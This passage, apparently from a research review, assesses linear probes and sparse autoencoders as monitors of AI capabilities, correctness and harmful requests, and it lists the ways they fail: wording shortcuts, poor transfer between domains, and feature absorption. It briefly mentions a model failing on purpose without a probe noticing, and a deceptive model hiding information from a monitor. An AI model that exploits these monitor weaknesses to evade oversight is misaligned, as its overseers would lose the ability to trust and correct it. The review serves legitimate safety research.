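The table gives the percentage of queries with all three labels right. The text baselines are classifiers that use word counts, short character sequences, or the output of a separate sentence-embedding network instead of the model's activations.

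| Model | Probe | Best text baseline | Model's own classification | Probe, misleading wording | Best text baseline, misleading wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02 | 85.98 | 68.04 | 60.45 | 38.64 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.50 | 85.98 | 59.67 | 62.27 | 38.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.78 | 85.98 | 69.46 | 60.91 | 38.64 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 92.50 | 85.98 | 54.35 | 58.18 | 38.64 |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so a text classifier can achieve most of the improvement over chance without looking inside the model. This is partly because of how Choo and colleagues defined the labels. They base the World Effect label on the explicit verb, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user obviously means to book one. A probe that recognised verbs would do well on that axis.

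To check for such shortcuts, TACIT tests its probes on 220 queries with misleading wording. One query mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a look-up in a live inventory, but the answer is already in the query. On this set, the probes beat the best text baseline by 19.55 to 23.64 percentage points, so they were using more than the baselines' cues. But the probes' accuracy fell by about a third. On queries that targeted Transformation, the Llama probe was right 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. TACIT's probes therefore pass the decodable test comfortably but pass the specific test only in part.

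The column for the model's own classification comes from asking each model to label the same queries, given the definitions and four examples. The probes scored 25 to 38 points higher. With Llama, only the probe was right on 29.6% of queries, and only the model was right on 3.6%. Llama's written answers were weakest on Source, at 78.80%, and nearly matched the probe on World Effect, at 98.04%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which had 1,600 examples to learn the annotators' conventions from, while the model had four. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or training might narrow the gap. Even so, asking a model which capabilities a request needs can be much less reliable than training a probe on its activations.

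These results don't show what the model can do, because the labels depend only on the query and are the same for all four models. A request to pay a bill has the same label whether or not the model has access to a bank account. Of the three things a signal might show, TACIT's probes detect only which capability a request calls for, not whether the model is using that capability or has it. Choo and colleagues also did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool. Since all eight classes appeared in training, the results don't show what would happen with a capability that nobody had labelled.

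### Whether the model will succeed

A correctness probe comes closer to ability, because its labels come from the model's own performance. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, asked six models trivia questions, saved the activation at the end of each question, and graded the answers. They then used a simpler method than logistic regression. If $\mu_{\text{true}}$ is the average activation for questions the model went on to answer correctly and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ is the average for the rest, the probe's direction is

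$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

and the score of a new question is how far its activation lies along $w$, measured from the midpoint of the two averages. The baselines were a classifier trained on embeddings of the question text, and the confidence each model stated when asked. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models, with the probe and the text classifier trained only on trivia.

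| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

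On trivia, the text classifier usually did slightly better than the probe. On new subjects, the classifier lost most of its advantage over guessing, while the probe kept much of its own. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the model's chances of answering correctly that the question's wording alone doesn't reveal.

The probe failed on word problems, but the trivia direction worked about as well on simple sums as on trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have different directions, though the result for simple sums makes this explanation less convincing. The difference may instead lie in how many steps an answer takes.

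A probe trained on the right subject can do better. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on maths and coding problems, and most reached an AUROC above 0.7. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, since longer tasks tend to be harder. To make sure the probe wasn't just measuring length, the study first subtracted from each activation the part that a linear function of length could predict.

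Probes predicted success less well when models reasoned for longer before answering. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, turning up the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B raised its accuracy on maths from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe reached 0.76, so some of the information was still in the activations, in a form that was harder for a linear probe to use. But the network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting the share of attempts that would succeed. A plausible reason for the drop in AUROC is that success depends more on what the model works out after reading the prompt, and activations saved before it writes its first word can't contain that. This is a serious limitation because current models do a great deal of such reasoning.

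Correctness probes may also detect that a question is hard for everyone. The same activations predicted how hard students find a problem (a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Still, the probe predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did, so its predictions contained some information about the model itself.

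Comparing a probe with human difficulty is a fairly weak test, because models tend to fail on the same things. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked vision-language models to predict how well they would do on kinds of task such as counting objects or reading text. When two kinds were compared, other models' average accuracy identified the harder one 94% of the time, while the model's own forecast did so 52% of the time. The probability that a model assigned to its answers on a few sample questions was more informative about its particular weaknesses. By this standard, a correctness probe shows something about one model's abilities only if it predicts better than other models' results do.

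Even then, the probe predicts success on one question under one set of conditions. A model that deliberately failed would receive the same "incorrect" label as one that couldn't do the task. When models in the trivia study replied that they didn't know, their activations lay at the far negative end of the direction. The probe may therefore be measuring confidence, which usually accompanies ability, rather than ability itself.

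### Hundreds of concepts at once

A capability monitor would need many probes. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, developed a general recipe for building them, which can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. At each layer, they fit a nonlinear predictor $f$ to the labels and compute

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

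where $\nabla f(x_i)$ shows how the prediction changes as the activation $x_i$ moves in each direction. The leading eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions that affect the prediction most. They refit the predictor with more emphasis on those directions, repeat this a few times, and finally train a second classifier on the readings from all the layers together.

The full method did only slightly better than logistic regression on familiar data. For detecting false answers in one benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 93.8%, while logistic regression on the best single layer scored 92.8%. The gap was larger when directions learned from question answering were reused to detect hallucinations in general, where logistic regression scored 71.0% and the best combination of layers scored 84.6%. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored only 65.2% on the first benchmark when asked to judge the same text.

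MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes a larger version that the team published in *Science*, covering 512 concepts. In the article's example, the team used about 100 prompts with the concept and 100 without. With one direction per layer for each concept, running all 512 probes on a 32-layer model with 4,096 dimensions takes about 67 million multiplications per token, under 1% of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process the token. But if each probe had a false-alarm rate of 1%, an ordinary input would set off about five of them.

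The 512 concepts were fears, kinds of expert, moods, places and personas. None of these is a capability, meaning something the model can do well or badly. A "conspiracy theorist" direction, for example, captures a manner of speaking. The closest result is from the earlier study, where Beaglehole and colleagues added a JavaScript direction while models restated a Python program. They ran 15 of the translations that GPT-4o had given top marks, and 14 worked, while the last needed one stray bracket removed. This shows that the direction can cause a model to translate code, but not that it affects how well the model translates, as the causal test requires.

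### Probes that read the wording

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives three reasons why an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may detect something that merely accompanies the category, be flexible enough to fit noise, or find information that later layers never use.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give an example of the first problem in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on seven models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts. The accuracy of one probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.4%.

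Some of that collapse could come from a misplaced cut-off. Each unfamiliar collection contained only harmful prompts, so if all the scores shifted downwards, accuracy would drop to nearly zero even if harmful prompts still scored higher than ordinary ones. Accuracy on unfamiliar ordinary prompts fell by only 4 to 21 points, which fits this explanation.

Wang and colleagues kept the form of each harmful prompt but replaced its content with something harmless, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled most of these prompts harmful, classifying only 8% to 37% correctly. After GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on the original datasets, so the probes' high scores there are not evidence that they detected anything beyond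 wording.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes for harmful requests with keyword matching. The probes did clearly better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but they lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A cut-off chosen on one dataset didn't carry over to another, which is a particular problem for products, where nearly all requests are harmless.

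A text baseline and a set of reworded prompts can expose this failure before anyone relies on the probe. The other control is to test the probe on whole domains absent from its training data. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, did this with probes that predict whether Gemma 3 4B will answer incorrectly. They used nine collections of medical questions, including patient forums and licensing exams, and five of reading-comprehension questions.

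| Training and test data | AUROC, medical | AUROC, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| A different collection of the same kind | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All the other collections of that kind, pooled for training | 0.627 | 0.763 |

Probes trained on medical questions and tested on reading questions, or the reverse, did no better than chance, averaging 0.500 in one direction and 0.489 in the other. This matters for proposals like the one from Kellogg and colleagues, which groups question answering across a hospital into a single capability family. A probe that detects errors on one patient portal might be nearly useless on another, even though both answer medical questions.

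Pooling the training data helped. Using only 250 of the activation's 2,560 coordinates also helped, raising the medical figure to 0.689. But 250 coordinates chosen at random gave 0.677, so most of the improvement came from having fewer weights to fit. Replacing the activations with SAE features made no reliable difference. Jafar and colleagues also looked at the coordinates that their main stability measure ranked highest across the medical collections. A high value went with the same outcome in all eight training collections for only 10.7% of these coordinates. For the rest, it went with errors in some collections and with correct answers in others.

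That kind of reversal can make a probe worse than guessing. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a benchmark of hallucinated answers. A new probe trained on the second benchmark scored 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the one learned on TruthfulQA. So the information was readable on both benchmarks, but the direction learned on the first was wrong for the second. Training on three datasets together improved transfer to an omitted one by 23 to 42 points for three of the chat models tested.

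How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe for Llama kept 81% of its advantage over guessing on other datasets, while the probes for Gemma and Qwen did worse than always giving the most common answer. Probes for other properties can also transfer poorly. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for a writer's language proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on new collections of writing, apparently because they had learned to recognise the language and the topic.

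### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible probe can do the work that researchers hope to find in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They studied part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, using activations from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 tags. "Run" might always be number 7, whatever the sentence. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word goes with which number. They defined a probe's selectivity as

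$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on real tags, but the network could have reached nearly the same score by memorising words. The linear probe's 71.2% on random tags is also rather high for a method that people often choose because it is too simple to memorise much.

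The control can change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do well because words are easier to identify from it. Most probing studies pick a layer by validation accuracy, which could favour layers that make words easier to identify.

A control task for TACIT might give each verb a random class. Testing on new domains already removes the benefit of memorising domains, but verbs such as "book" and "calculate" appear in every domain.

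*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the study also trained probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The original probes outperformed these controls in all 50 cases, with an AUROC that was on average 0.26 higher for the Qwen model and 0.28 higher for the Llama model.

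### Information that the model does not use

A probe can pass all these controls and still detect something that has no effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the standard check for this to Elazar and colleagues, who in 2021 removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property poorly predicted how much the model relied on it.

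Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how training the probe can cause the problem. They used Llama-2-7B and the birth years of famous people, for which earlier work had found a direction that the model uses. They fitted several linear probes for birth year and tested each by swapping components between activations. Suppose the model is about to complete a sentence about someone born in the 1920s. Replacing the activation's component along the probe's direction with the component from someone born in the 1980s should move the answer towards the 1980s if the model uses that direction.

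The probe that fitted the birth years best had no penalty on its weights, and swapping it left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe with a strong penalty fitted the years almost four times worse, but swapping it cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained specifically to make the swaps work.

The reason lies in how linear regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

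$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the activation and the target along that direction, $\sigma^2$ is the activation's variance, $\lambda$ is the penalty and $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose the model uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and ignores another with variance 0.0001, which has a covariance of 0.001 by chance. With no penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the useless direction dominates. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, they become about 0.50 and 0.10.

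Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the Llama probes on the same 8,000 prompts, so some of the unpenalised probe's accuracy comes from overfitting. But they found the same pattern in a small transformer where they could list every possible input up to a fixed length, which left no sampling noise to overfit. They recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions instead of by accuracy. For exploit writing, that would mean choosing the probe where intervening along its direction most changes whether exploits work, which requires far more testing than measuring accuracy on held-out labels.

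A failed intervention is weak evidence that a model does not use a property. Llama used a birth-year direction that the most accurate probe missed, and the probe missed it for a different reason from the one Garg and colleagues identified.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the activation that corresponded to the objects changed the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those parts. A monitor built from these probes would have almost entirely missed the counting. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the same parts, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

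## Tests of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, whereas a probe can only find categories that researchers have already chosen and labelled. In principle, an SAE could therefore show whether a model has a unit for exploit writing or summarisation, and reveal units that nobody has thought to name. So far, SAEs have been better at suggesting such units than at detecting them reliably.

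### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, the code $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

Here $W_e$ and $b_e$ are learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. If the model's activations have 2,304 numbers, the code might have 65,536. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

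Each direction $d_i$ is an entry in the dictionary, and $z_i$ is how active that entry is. Researchers call the entries features, though they may not match the features that the model itself uses. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so that the SAE reconstructs each activation from only a few features. The directions have a fixed length of 1, since making them longer could otherwise lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features.

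Suppose an activation extends 0.9 along one feature's direction and 0.1 along another, the two directions are perpendicular, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The exact code, (0.9, 0.1), has no error but has a penalty of 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40. The code (0.7, 0) has an error of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 and a penalty of 0.28, for a total of 0.33, which is the lowest possible. The best code therefore reduces the strong feature from 0.9 to 0.7 and drops the weak one. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ largest numbers in each code and sets the rest to zero.

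The features start out without names, so researchers label each one by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking an LLM what they have in common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the labels in a typical way. They gave a second LLM the label and 100 other passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to pick out that half. The second LLM's accuracy is the feature's interpretability score. A high score means that the label fits the text that activates the feature, but it is not evidence about how the feature affects the output.

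Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAEs to a small transformer and found features for DNA sequences, legal language and base64, a way of writing data as text. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a model's true features.

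### Dictionaries that disagree

An early sign of difficulty was that a larger SAE replaced the base64 feature with three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It does little harm if the new features together cover everything the original did, because a monitor can watch all of them.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that an SAE's size affects what its features cover as well as how detailed they are. They asked whether SAEs find a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, on the small language model GPT-2, and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the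 smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding unmatched features usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been incomplete.

Larger SAEs have a different problem, because the penalty on active features encourages them to combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can reduce the penalty by using nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one.

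Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The second SAE broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown is approximate.

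Dictionary size may partly determine which capabilities a model appears to have. One SAE might have separate features for summarising and for medical text, while a larger one might have a feature for summarising medical text and none for summarising in general.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that an SAE's set of features is a useful way to break down activations, but should not be read as a complete list of the features the model uses.

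The disagreement may matter less than that figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that recur between runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The non-recurring features have little individual effect and mostly respond to uncommon surface patterns. They also reflect small subspaces that do recur but are divided up differently in each run. This fits the advice from Zaghw and colleagues to intervene on a whole block of coordinates. If a capability occupies such a subspace, researchers might find it by comparing several SAEs, but no single feature would reliably represent it.

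### Features that miss part of their category

Feature absorption is a more serious problem for monitoring, because a feature can appear to match its label but fail to activate on some of the cases the label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using spelling, which has unambiguous correct answers. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature appeared to represent words starting with S. It activated on most of them but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly.

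A feature for the word "short" was representing the first letter in place of the main "starts with S" feature. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it made the model much less likely to give S as the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

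The penalty on active features produces absorption whenever one feature implies another. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, and the word "short" needs both at strength 1. Using two features gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between them can give the same reconstruction at strength $\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The SAE then has to keep the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include too much of that direction.

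An exploit-writing feature could fail in the same way. If the dictionary also has a feature for database attacks, the exploit-writing feature might not activate on those attacks. Its label would still score well, because every passage that activated it would contain an exploit. The check compares these passages with random ones, which would rarely include a database attack. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs, and none of the SAEs matched the linear probe.

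Rewording a passage can also deactivate a feature. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that was active on one text stayed active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and looked at rare features, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. As the number of features allowed to be active at once rose from 32 to 128, the share that stayed active on a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would favour those whose rare features respond less reliably to paraphrases.

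Rare features tend to be barely strong enough to be selected, so a small change in wording can let others displace them. Features that were active on at least half of activations survived rewording much more often. Changing the training method raised the survival rate of rare features by about 9 percentage points. Some rare features may track wording itself, and a paraphrase should deactivate those, but a feature for an uncommon capability such as exploit writing should stay active.

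### Whether reasoning has a feature

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a capability, in this case reasoning, corresponds to SAE features. Earlier studies had compared feature activations on step-by-step reasoning and on other text, and treated the features that differed most as reasoning features. But written reasoning also uses certain words more often, such as "wait", "but" and "let", and a feature that responds only to those words would differ just as much.

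Their theorem gives a reason to expect SAEs to pick up the vocabulary. It represents an activation on reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as the word "wait", and $a$ is the cue's strength. The rest of the reasoning, $g$, varies randomly across $n$ other perpendicular directions, with a variance of $1/n$ in each. Its expected energy, or squared length, is therefore 1. The dictionary contains all the right directions, so the only obstacle to a perfect reconstruction is the cost on active features. The theorem says that the expected share of energy recovered from $bg$ is at most

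$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With $\lambda/b = 0.5$, the bound falls quickly as the reasoning spreads over more directions:

| Directions ($n$) | $u$ | Most energy the code can recover |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% |
| 64 | 2 | 5.4% |
| 256 | 4 | 0.007% |

As in the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty shrinks every entry in the code by $\lambda/2$, here $0.25b$, and removes any entry smaller than that. With 16 directions, a typical entry is $b/\sqrt{16} = 0.25b$, so some entries shrink without being removed. With 256 directions, a typical entry is about $0.06b$, and only entries more than four times that size would remain. A cue of strength $b$ lies along a single direction, so it keeps $0.75b$, or 56% of its energy.

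The theorem assumes that reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, with none more consistent than the rest. Someone who believes that reasoning has its own feature would dispute that assumption. A real SAE could also learn a new direction for any combination of directions that keeps recurring. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and their argument depends mostly on the experiments.

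The tests covered 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. The six models had between 2 and 12 billion parameters. One set of texts came from 1,000 hard maths problems with worked reasoning, and the other from 6,000 questions and answers on many subjects. General web text served as the comparison.

In each configuration, they kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between a feature's average activations on reasoning and web text, divided by the standard deviation. The average $d$ of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04 for the three main models. If activations followed bell curves, a $d$ of 1 would mean that a random reasoning passage activated the feature more strongly than a random web passage 76% of the time. The typical feature was therefore only a moderate detector of reasoning text.

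Next, Ma and colleagues found the words that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. One method added three words at the start, and another added a three-word phrase at a random position. Depending on the configuration, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates, counting effects as small as a $d$ of 0.2. In the main models, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed a large effect, with a $d$ of at least 0.8. Ma and colleagues classified each candidate by whichever method affected it most, which makes these percentages higher than any one method would give.

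They then took up to 20 of the remaining candidates from each configuration of the main models, 248 in all, and had Gemini 3 Pro try to write counterexamples. It first guessed what each feature responded to. It then tried to write passages that contained no reasoning but activated the feature to more than half its highest level on reasoning text, and to paraphrase real reasoning so that the activation stayed below 5% of that level. It had ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

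None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something else. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

These results are strong evidence that choosing features by contrast produces misleading labels, but weaker evidence that no reasoning feature exists. An LLM searching for counterexamples might also find them for features that represent uncontroversial concepts. Running the same procedure on a feature for French text would show how strict the test is. Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time, and they acknowledge that reasoning could be spread across many. The models were also reading finished reasoning, so even a feature that passed might detect reasoning in the text without indicating that the model was doing any.

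Ma and colleagues ran a small steering experiment that is hard to interpret. They added the direction of each of the top three features for Gemma 3 12B at twice that feature's highest observed activation.

| Feature | AIME (competition maths), before and after | GPQA (science questions), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26.7% → 20.0% | 37.9% → 13.6% |
| Second | 26.7% → 10.0% | 37.9% → 20.2% |
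| Third | 26.7% → 26.7% | 37.9% → 33.3% |

A fall of 24 percentage points is large, although their abstract calls these changes minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is worse than guessing, which suggests that such strong steering disrupted the model's answers in general. Ablating the features would have better tested whether reasoning depends on them.

### Good scores from nearly random dictionaries

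Better SAEs might still find capability features, but researchers would need a way to recognise a better SAE. Korznikov and colleagues tested the usual measures of SAE quality, starting with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, with some directions appearing far more often than others. They trained SAEs of four leading designs on this data, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

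All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as a fairly good reconstruction. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and almost all of those were the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The test was demanding because two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1, so 20 active features interfere with one another much more than they would in a model with thousands of dimensions. TopK still recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common. In the same setting, BatchTopK, a similar method that limits activity across a batch of tokens, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions but explained about 67% of the variance.

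Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose ability to learn they had restricted. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction starts out random and has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting position. Its scores were close to those of normal SAEs:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
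| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of classifying text with the best single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen dictionary is only partly random. A direction made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular, learned direction stays within the limit, and it can respond strongly to the learned part. Completely frozen directions did worse on some measures. They explained 58% of the variance in one comparison and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing in another.

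On classification, however, one SAE with completely frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as its trained counterpart. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. If so, a feature that picks out exploit writing fairly well is little evidence that the model has a unit for it. The researchers criticize the measures, but do not conclude that SAEs are useless.

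Some of the measures also fail more basic checks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six from SAEBench, the standard collection. Two of them resemble the specific test:

- **Targeted Probe Perturbation** ablates the features most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks that a probe for that category suffers more than probes for the others.
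- **Spurious Correlation Removal** starts with a deliberately biased probe, trained for instance on data where all the doctors are men, and checks whether ablating the features for gender removes the bias.

When 500 features were ablated, scores on both benchmarks fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On artificial data, Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting of 10 features. Chanin recommends against using either benchmark.

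The most reliable measure was a version of the classification test that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even it did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin compared four variants of one design and trained each from three random seeds. On nine of the benchmark settings, a different variant scored best with each seed. A small reported improvement in SAE design may therefore be noise, which makes it hard to know whether the field is getting closer to the right features.

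### SAE features and plain probes

An SAE could still be useful for monitoring if its features made better classifiers than raw activations, even if they weren't the units the model itself uses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this under three difficult conditions: little training data, noisy labels, and test data unlike the training data. According to Chanin's summary, probes on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression in all three. Also in 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similarly negative results on a safety-related task, and their team made SAE research a lower priority.

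Tillman and Mossing had more success at OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). They trained an SAE with 512,000 features on GPT-4o and used it to detect harassment, violence, incorrect answers and the sentiment of film reviews. For each feature, they took its highest activation in the passage (max-pooling). They then trained a linear probe on the 1,000 features that best separated the two classes.

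With enough training data, probes on max-pooled SAE features generally beat a plain probe on the last token's activation. The advantage depended on max-pooling, even though max-pooling made probes on raw activations worse. A plausible reason is that a high peak in an SAE feature can mean that a threat appeared somewhere in the passage, while a peak in one raw coordinate has no such simple meaning. With plentiful data, 10 SAE features were enough for a competitive harassment detector, which would be much easier to inspect than a probe with thousands of weights.

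When Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, however, the SAE probes lost more of their performance than plain probes did. The methods performed more alike on a shift between single messages and conversations.

Another method worked better when labelled data were scarce. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a plain probe on the activation just before the model's answer. These probes transferred at least as well as ordinary ones in all four comparisons, and roughly matched the SAE probes when data were plentiful. However, the model has to process the passage again with the question added. Tillman and Mossing also warn that the question could prompt a deceptive model to hide information, which isn't a risk with a probe that only uses activations from the original run.

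Three of the four tasks concern the content or tone of a passage, and the fourth concerns whether an answer is correct. None tests whether a monitor can identify which capability a model is using. Still, for categories that researchers can already label, the evidence gives little reason to prefer SAE features to a well-designed probe.

### Finding functions that nobody has labelled

The case for SAEs is stronger when they are used for discovery, as the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* recommends. A feature that misses half its cases, or that disappears when the SAE is retrained, can still lead researchers to a pattern they hadn't considered. They can then label examples of it and train a probe to detect it. Even the failed candidates in Ma and colleagues' study were useful in this way, because they revealed the stock phrases that a reasoning probe would need to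 ignore.

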